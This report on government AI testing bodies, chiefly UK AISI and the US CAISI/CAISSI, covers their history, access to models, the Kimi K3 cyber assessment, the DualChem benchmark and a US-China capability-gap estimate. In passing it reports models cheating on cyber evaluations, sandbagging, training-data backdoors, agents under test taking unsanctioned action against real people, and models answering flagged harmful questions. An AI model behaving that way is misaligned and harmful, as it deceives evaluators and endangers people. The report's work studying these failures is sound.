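# Government AI testing bodies and national AI strategy: what the US AI Safety Institute and its counterparts can contribute

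## What government AI testing bodies are and what strategy capacity means

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that mainly measures what advanced AI models can do and how safe they are. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a smaller US body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both date from November 2023. The US body was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

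Governments created these bodies mainly to find out whether new models are dangerous. Governments also have to decide what to do about AI more broadly, including what to fund, what to protect and how soon to act. Strategy capacity is a government's ability to understand where AI is going, work out its options, choose among them and revise the choice. How much testing models can add to that ability is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the bodies were set up to do.

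An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. During training, the developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model behaves. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Many run only on their developers' servers, and customers pay for access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and run it. This lets testing bodies examine the model without asking permission, but it also lets people who mean harm use it.

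An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, safeguards or behaviour. Evaluators may test hacking ability, for example, by giving a model programs with known flaws and counting how many it breaks into. They test safeguards by trying to persuade the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse.

### How the institutes began

The UK government acted first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate its efforts on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute that month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped these three and asked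 what they had in common.

Araujo and colleagues found that the institutes shared three traits. They dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. They were part of government, with the Japanese institute in an agency of the economy ministry and the US institute in NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Technical specialists made up their core. Araujo and colleagues think that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refuses a public body may face stricter measures later. It may also have let them see sensitive information from other agencies. None of the three institutes had the power to regulate.

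The testing bodies' focus on safety came from the Bletchley summit, where governments signed a declaration about the most capable general-purpose models. The governments worried about deliberate misuse and about systems that people could not control. Cybersecurity and biotechnology concerned them most, and those subjects still dominate what the testing bodies measure.

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations at the centre of all three. Research covers what models can do and how to test them well. Work on standards turns these testing methods into guidelines for companies and other governments. An early example is the US institute's 2024 draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. Cooperation includes agreements with developers, such as those the US institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024,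 and information sharing with institutes abroad.

The institutes differed more in practice than this scheme suggests. By October 2024 only the UK institute had published substantial evaluation work. It had tested models' ability to help with cyberattacks, their expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, their ability to take long sequences of actions without supervision, and how well their safeguards resisted users' attempts to get around them. It had also publicly released its testing software, Inspect. The US institute had detailed plans but had not published an overview of its evaluations. The Japanese institute planned to draw on evaluations from other countries and had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The "first wave" label therefore groups the institutes partly by what they intended to do. It is still useful because other bodies with similar tasks are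 different kinds of organization. The EU AI Office, for instance, evaluates models but also regulates the whole EU market for AI.

### How the names and aims changed

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before release, informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments about new capabilities and risks, and funds research into solutions. Its research areas include cyber misuse and the strength of safeguards, but also whether AI systems behave as intended, how AI could influence people's views, and how society can become more resilient as critical sectors adopt the technology.

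The US change went further. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was considering that name in late May 2025, and that an early draft of the press release kept largely the same responsibilities. The final name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it on 3 June 2025, according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a post published the next day by the advocacy group ARI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he objected to "censorship and regulations" that in his view had passed for national security, and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". NIST (2025) confirmed in its announcements that month that the body would keep its place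 in the government.

Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks:

- develop security guidelines and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international AI competition;
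- look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
- coordinate with other parts of the government, among them the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work for US dominance of international standards.

The first two continue the AI Safety Institute's work but cover a narrower range of risks. The third has no counterpart among the institute's 2024 goals, which were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practice and support coordination. Of the six, the third bears most directly on national strategy.

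The next change was mostly one of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. SI in the order means whatever US law already defines as AI, Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, although the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Superintelligence ordinarily has a narrower meaning, AI far beyond human ability. The order is the likely reason for the name CAISSI, which was in use by 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, in nearly the same words,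 with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The four activities

Strategy capacity can usefully be split into four activities, since different people may be good at each. Measuring means finding out what is true now, such as how well a model does on a test. Estimating means using measurements to judge something that nobody has measured directly, such as what models will be able to do next year. Working out options means identifying which actions are open to the government, what each would cost and what it would probably achieve. Deciding means picking an action, putting money and authority behind it, and changing course if later evidence justifies it.

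Here is an example of the four, with invented numbers. A testing body gives several models 200 programs, each with a security flaw known to the testers, and measures how many flaws each model finds. The best closed model finds 120, and the best open-weight model finds 50. Eight months earlier, the best closed model at the time had also found 50.

An analyst then estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months on this test. If the lag holds, in about eight months anyone will be able to download a model that finds 120 of the flaws. This forecast could be wrong because the lag may change, and the test programs may be easier to break into than a real hospital's software. A careful analyst would give a range, perhaps five to twelve months.

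Next, officials work out what the health ministry could do in the meantime. It could pay security firms to go through hospital software with the best closed model and repair what they find. It could press developers to delay the release of open-weight models with strong hacking skills, or it could wait. To compare these options, the officials need facts that model tests don't provide, such as how many engineers are available and how long hospitals take to install an update. If installing an update takes a year, the repair programme will come too late for many hospitals, however accurate the test scores were.

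Finally, suppose the minister decides to pay for the repairs, starting with the largest hospitals, and to look at new test results in three months. The repair programme is an example of a strategic opportunity, an action that would improve a country's position or safety and that is often available to its government only for a limited time. In this case, the opportunity lasts only as long as the lag, because once the open-weight models catch up, attackers can search the same software with the same skill.

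The institutes' founders mainly had the first activity in mind. Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as tests that should lead to predefined actions when a model passes or fails, so the evaluator only has to report the result. The hospital case is harder because nobody had decided what should happen after a score of 50. Araujo and colleagues also argue that a high-level ministry or a group of agencies is better suited than a safety institute to setting AI policy as a whole. They think the field is too large for an institute, and that the institutes have done well by staying small and specialised. They also report that some analysts think the institutes specialise too much and neglect matters such as national competitiveness and innovation.

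Since June 2025 the US body has had at least a small role in the second activity. Its tasks include assessing "the state of international AI competition", which must be estimated because test scores don't measure it directly. None of its six tasks, however, is to draw up options for the government or to recommend one. Opposing foreign regulation, which may look like strategy, means carrying out a policy that somebody else has already chosen. UK AISI informs policymakers but, by its own description, does not draw up options for them either.

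### The 2021 proposal to measure and monitor AI

The idea that governments should measure AI is older than the institutes, and it originally covered more than safety testing. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) started from the complaint that AI kept surprising governments. Facial recognition and convincing fake videos had spread before officials understood them, although researchers had been working publicly on the underlying methods for years. Governments had no regular source of information about AI comparable to inflation figures or traffic counts. They relied on convening experts, which was slow and left gaps.

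Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure and monitor AI. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. A government that monitors several things can also compare trends. For instance, if AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, the government might act to correct the balance.

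Whittlestone and Clark's long list of things to measure included the performance and fairness of systems on the market, the rate at which different sectors adopt AI, the research strengths of different countries, and the applications that might become possible in two to five years. In this report's terms, they were asking for measuring and a good deal of estimating. They wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core data, even if outside researchers did some of the work, so that measurement would fit policymakers' needs and the public sector would gain people who understood the technology.

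They expected the information to give early warning of threats and to help governments steer AI in the "most societally and economically beneficial directions". They suggested that a government could do this steering by measuring and ranking the systems on sale, which would reward the makers of good ones. It could also find out which groups of people existing datasets leave out, and pay for data to fill the gaps. It could develop better tests in commercially important fields to speed up progress there, or learn from the sectors that adopted AI first how others might use it.

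There is little evidence for this half of the claim, and the best example in the paper concerns harm. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial face-analysis systems from five companies and found that they worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM, one of the five, updated its systems in response. NIST then tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019 and found significant differences between demographic groups. IBM's response shows that publishing a measurement can lead a company to change its product without any new law. Whittlestone and Clark had only plausible mechanisms and suggestions for pilot projects to support the idea that measurement can also point a government to uses of AI it would otherwise have missed.

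They also predicted several consequences if governments did nothing, including that private interests would fill the gap with measurement schemes that suited their own commercial ends. This proved only partly right. Safety evaluation did take off outside government, in late 2022 and early 2023 according to Araujo and colleagues, but both companies and non-profit research groups were doing it.

### What governments have built since

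Testing individual models is the part of the proposal that has advanced furthest, and governments have gone beyond it in one respect. Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials examine products as any customer could, explicitly without privileged access to company information. UK AISI now has such access to leading models before release, though developers still grant it voluntarily. The original approach still suffices for open-weight models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June.

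Methods have also advanced. NIST has published a report on the statistics of evaluating language models and another on current practices and difficulties after a system is deployed. CAISSI has published a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027. UK AISI and CAISI have worked together, and an international network of measurement bodies has published a list of key practices and open questions. UK AISI also does some monitoring in the 2021 sense through its Frontier AI Trends Report, which tracks developments across models. The US series was interrupted when CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

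Testing bodies do much less work on AI's benefits and its spread through the economy. All seven of UK AISI's listed research areas concern risks or protection against them. The US has started some work in this area. CAISI agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluations at the purchasing stage. These tests could help agencies find useful systems as well as avoid bad ones. NIST has also announced a consortium on AI innovation and adoption, with six groups working on measurement and evaluation.

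The stated tasks of UK AISI and CAISI don't include keeping a national record of harms from AI, comparing countries' research output or tracking AI spending by sector, all of which Whittlestone and Clark suggested as pilots. CAISI's task of assessing the adoption of foreign systems comes closest to the last. Other agencies may well collect some of these figures, as statistical offices already survey businesses on many subjects. But neither body has the job of bringing the different series together close to policymakers. The 2021 plan depended on this so that somebody could notice, for example, that models had become good at a task which hospitals were still paying to have done slowly by hand.

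## Choosing the questions and getting access to the models

Testing bodies can run only a small part of the tests that a government would find useful, so someone has to choose which ones to run. A government with a decision to make does better to start from that decision than to start from the model and check which tasks it can do, as most benchmarks do. Officials first name the decision, then the fact that could change it, then a test that bears on that fact, and finally the kind of access that the test requires. Tests whose results could not change the decision are a lower priority.

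*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies this approach to dangerous abilities. The evaluator specifies the harm and how serious it must be to count, then who might cause it and what tools that person already has. The evaluator then identifies the bottleneck, the point where the person would normally fail, and how the model changes it. The model might make the work faster, easier to hide, or possible for someone with less training. The relevant risk is what the model adds to existing tools, so a model that only repeats what is in any textbook adds little risk, even if it scores high.

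A NIST draft from August 2026 similarly gives organisations a four-stage method for building tests around their own objectives, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains.

### Three questions and the decisions behind them

In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money, listed three questions it thinks AI policy has to answer. How capable must an open-weight model be before it poses an unacceptable biosecurity risk? How far ahead of their Chinese competitors are US labs, and what does that imply for export controls? Do foreign models contain backdoors that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure?

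Testing a model for biosecurity risks helps the government decide whether to ask or require the developer to keep the model's parameters private. The government has to decide before the parameters are published. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so nobody can recall the copies. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, but the point about copies doesn't depend on that view.

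The most direct test here is an uplift study. Evaluators give one group of people the model and another group only existing tools, set both groups the same harmless stand-in tasks, and compare the results. The measured uplift depends heavily on which existing tools the second group gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people complete 30% of the tasks with a search engine, 44% with an open-weight model, and 48% with the new model. The new model adds 18 points over the search engine but only four over the open-weight model, which attackers can already download. The release decision depends mainly on the four-point gain. But a series of releases that each add four points would look harmless one at a time, so a careful tester reports both figures.

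Uplift studies are slow, and question sets are a cheaper substitute if the questions are hard enough. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer show differences between models. Some difficult tasks still do, and recent gains were concentrated in them. In theory, these tasks also matter most for real-world risk.

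Testers also have to consider how people could modify an open-weight model. UK AISI studied one protection for open-weight protein models, removing dangerous material from the data before training. This was effective and selective, but it might not survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). Testing only the published version could therefore understate the danger.

None of these tests can show what level of risk is unacceptable. That depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how likely the police are to stop them, and how much honest researchers gain from open models. The answer is also partly a value judgement, which politicians should make.

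Measuring the US lead over China would help officials decide on export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Testers can give both countries' models the same tasks and work out how much earlier the leader reached a given score. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. This comparison covers only cyber tasks and is between open and closed models rather than between countries.

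Even an exact measure of the lead would not settle the export question, because no test can show how large the lead would have been without the controls. A lead of eight months could mean that the controls work and should stay, or that the US could safely relax them. If the lead is only two months, the controls could have failed, or they could be the only reason there is a lead at all. To choose between these explanations, officials need evidence on how many chips Chinese labs have and how much more the labs could do with better ones.

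Backdoors matter for decisions about use, such as whether an electricity company may run a foreign model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called a trigger. Testers can try many inputs and watch for sudden changes in behaviour, and can also examine the model's parameters if they have them. IFP calls the design of such tests an open research problem. Work by UK AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that planting a backdoor by slipping doctored examples into the training data may be easier than people believed.

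Finding a backdoor would settle the matter, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence that the model is clean. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion a day would need about 270 million years to try them all. Real search methods are much more efficient than trying every sequence, but they can't yet certify that a model has no backdoor. The official therefore has to decide without knowing whether it has one, and might allow the model only where sabotage would do little damage.

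### What each route of access shows

The simplest route is to use a released model as any customer would. This works well for finding out what an ordinary user can get from the product with its safeguards on, but poorly for measuring ability, since a model that refuses a task might still be able to do it. The test also comes too late to affect the release. The questions pass through the developer's servers, which can spoil a held-out benchmark, a set of tasks that testers keep private so that no model can train on it.

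Downloading an open-weight model avoids that problem. The tester can run it on government machines, repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later, and strip out the safeguards as an attacker would. But the tester usually still can't see the training data or any better model the company has not published. Testing a downloaded model also comes too late to inform the decision on whether to publish it.

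A testing body needs the developer's consent to examine a closed model before release. Developers give this consent through voluntary agreements, which they have no legal obligation to sign. According to MeriTalk, CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements also cover testing after release and in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

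Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The purpose is to see what a model can do without safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This is the relevant measure of capability if the safeguards might fail or somebody might steal the model.

Such testing can be dangerous, so a testing body that asks for the less restricted version of a model also has to be able to contain it. UK AISI tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Some of the AI agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. By October the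 institute had tightened the security of its evaluations, but it acknowledged that more work remained.

Developers withhold a good deal from testers even under an agreement. UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Developers also choose which models to hand over. CAISI has worked on unreleased models, so some internal models do reach testers, but testers may never hear about the others.

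This can distort estimates of one country's lead over another. Suppose a US lab's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, while a Chinese lab's is one month ahead. Comparing the public models would understate the US lead by five months.

Giving testers access to a model also doesn't give the rest of the government access. IFP points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend US infrastructure, still lacked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, although the model was much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models. Even a good evaluation would not have let the agency use the model to look for flaws in the systems it protects.

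Research agreements with companies cover shared work, and may or may not include access to a model for testing. UK AISI's May 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers evaluations of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on how society can withstand AI's effects. UK AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a similar agreement in December 2025. Collaboration can reach further into a company than a model test does, depending on what the company will share. For instance, UK AISI staff have run attacks to find weaknesses in frontier AI companies' internal monitoring systems.

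### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Testing bodies can also pool their access and methods. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and model access. They published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both US companies provided their models before release. In July 2026 the two bodies assessed a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow.

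The testers had little time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. The testers published their results on 23 July. They could hardly have stopped the parameters from being published, but cyber defenders learned a few days early what anybody would soon be able to download.

The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a small selection of tests, and they chose two. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to develop a working attack, and the score reflects how far it gets. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

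The testers switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed US models so that refusals would not hide their abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. For the network attack, the testers gave it ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program runs, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In the network simulation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them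 in six or seven attempts out of ten.

The attempts varied widely. All ten averaged 17 steps, but the successful one completed 32, so the other nine averaged only about 15. The success rate is very uncertain. With one success in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 45%. The testers can say with confidence that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but not how often it would.

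UK AISI ran the same simulation in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which reached step 22 on average and completed three attempts in ten, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, reached step 16 on average. If the conditions were similar, Kimi K3's score in July was slightly above Claude Opus 4.6's and well below Claude Mythos Preview's.

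UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and listed several limits. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. The simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers built in a path to the goal. The testers therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it network access.

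The comparison is also limited because the US scores come from models without their safeguards, while the public versions have them switched on. The difference between 17 and 28.5 therefore reflects maximum ability, which is roughly what an official working on export controls wants to know. A hospital's security chief cares more about what a criminal can use, and there the gap may be smaller, because the strongest US models refuse at least some requests that Kimi K3 accepts.

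### DualChem and the Scale AI agreement

UK AISI and CAISI could assess Kimi K3 within a week because suitable tests already existed. Many subjects have no suitable tests, and a testing body that lacks the staff to build them can commission them. The US AI Safety Institute did this in February 2025 through an agreement with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services for AI. Scale AI announced that the two would develop tests together and that model developers of any size could have Scale run them. Each developer would decide whether to share its results with the government. Scale said the tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding.

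The first benchmark, on chemistry, appeared in October 2026. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that Scale had asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Government experts also helped decide what the questions should cover. This follows the decision-first method fairly well, since the public body chooses what to test and the contractor builds the benchmark.

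*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions written by chemists and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level expertise. The chemists wrote each question so that it could come from an honest researcher or from somebody planning harm. Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also found that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. How much this improvement adds to the risk depends on what else such a person could use, as in the invented biology example.

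The finding about refusals is probably more useful to officials. Models often identified a question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. Their assessments of how serious the danger was agreed only weakly with the experts'. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Sehwag concludes that refusals may not be enough, which matters to a government deciding whether to rely on them as the main protection. The benchmark can't show how many people would misuse the answers or what score should trigger action. Fenkell said the government has to make the policy decisions.

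Scale kept the questions private so that the scores would reflect ability rather than memory. ExploitBench is public, so later models may have seen its tasks in training. To reduce this problem, NIST has started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which another of its divisions runs. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, and the first tasks involve image analysis.

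The main weakness of the DualChem approach was that it was slow. The first benchmark came twenty months after the agreement, and AI models changed a great deal in that time. A government that wants a commissioned test for a decision in 2028 should probably choose the subject now. Fenkell said Scale could "easily" build such tests in any domain the government cares about, though Scale has a commercial interest in doing so.

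Commissioned tests can also measure whether AI is useful. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Scale on a test of 1,860 legal scenarios under Singapore law (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). They ran 19 models on it, partly to see whether a model notices that facts are missing and asks for them, which a justice ministry would want to know before offering the public an AI adviser.

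### How the testing goes wrong

Testing bodies are under constant pressure to test what is easy to test. Questions with fixed answers take little effort to run and score, but a high score is easily mistaken for evidence of broader ability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned about this in its 2024 advice to NIST. A model may answer chemistry questions well and still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. IFP adds that companies already do general capability tests well, so its proposed budget for CAISI assigns few staff to them.

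A score can also misrepresent what a model can do. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. A flawed question can also make a capable model fail. Fixing these errors is laborious because evaluators have to read records of what the model did, which IFP says can run to hundreds of pages.

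A different error is under-elicitation, where testers get less out of a model than a determined user would. This can happen if they stop it too early or give it poor tools. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changed both models' measured ability and the apparent pace of progress at the frontier. Kimi K3's single success came within 100 million tokens, and an attacker with more money could run it for longer. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and UK AISI has tested ten methods for detecting this. For release decisions, under-elicitation is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

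The third common failure is to rely on access that somebody else can withdraw. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Five months later it was shut out when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The White House wanted US systems to be secure before partners saw the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It was Anthropic's second refusal to submit a model in a month.

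The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. Until then, UK AISI could only wait or test publicly available models. A delay of a few weeks matters because testing before release is meant to find problems while the developer can still fix them in private.

The US body also depends on the companies' goodwill, although it is much closer to them. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The accord that six US companies signed at the end of September also consists of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

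Until the law changes, a testing body can only partly protect itself against losing access to closed models. It can keep its own private tests ready and practise on open-weight models, which no developer can take back. It could then keep tracking what attackers can download, but it would learn about the strongest closed models only when everyone else does.

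## Turning test scores into a national estimate: the US-China capability gap

The Kimi K3 tests compared a few models with one another, but officials who set export controls want to compare countries, and they usually want the gap expressed as a length of time. On 1 May 2026, after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model's capabilities trailed the US frontier by about eight months.

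CAISI's earlier reports on Chinese models gave the differences as percentages. In September 2025 it compared three older DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That December, CAISI (2025) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the strongest Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Such percentages are hard to compare over time because they depend on how difficult the tasks are. A gap measured in months avoids that problem, but calculating it takes several more steps, each of which involves a choice.

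### How CAISI designed the evaluation

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It weighted the domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks equally within each domain. The table shows the resulting weights and the scores of V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Domain | Benchmark and task | Weight | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles | 20% | 71% | 32% |
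| Software | SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real programs | 10% | 81% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 10% | 78% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience: olympiad and research problems | 10% | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level questions | 10% | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set: abstract puzzles | 20% | 79% | 46% |
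| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025: competition problems | 6.7% | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024: competition problems | 6.7% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025: competition problems | 6.7% | 99% | 96% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. A plain average over the nine benchmarks puts GPT-5.5 about 14 percentage points ahead. Weighting each domain equally raises the lead to 20 points, because the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their domain, and V4 Pro did badly on both. Equal weighting is a reasonable default, though no theory of intelligence requires it.

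Two of the nine benchmarks are held out. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 set and calls it "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. CAISI also committed to the whole suite in advance, so it could not drop a benchmark after seeing the results.

A badly configured copy of a model can score below its real ability. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, then checked that it could reproduce the score DeepSeek published for GPQA-Diamond. It also controlled the token budgets and the software that lets a model act as an agent, so that neither would favour one country's models.

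### From answers to points

CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If one pupil takes an easy exam and another takes a hard one, examiners can't compare their marks directly. But if other pupils take both exams, examiners can work out how much harder the second is and put everyone on the same scale. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its trend uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models, which lets it compare V4 Pro with older models that took partly different tests.

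Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises and 0% as ability falls. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. This is the simplest version of the theory, with one number per model and one per task, and CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

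CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale like that of chess ratings. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

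GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 Pro 800. That 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving any given task, because 10^(460/400) is about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, or a success rate of about 93%. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99% of the time, a gain of only nine percentage points.

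The benchmark scores suggest a smaller gap than this. Even on the hacking puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, GPT-5.5 has only about five times the odds of success. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves one task 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.6% and 43% of the time, for an average of 71%. Comparing the two averages would give GPT-5.5 only two and a half times the odds.

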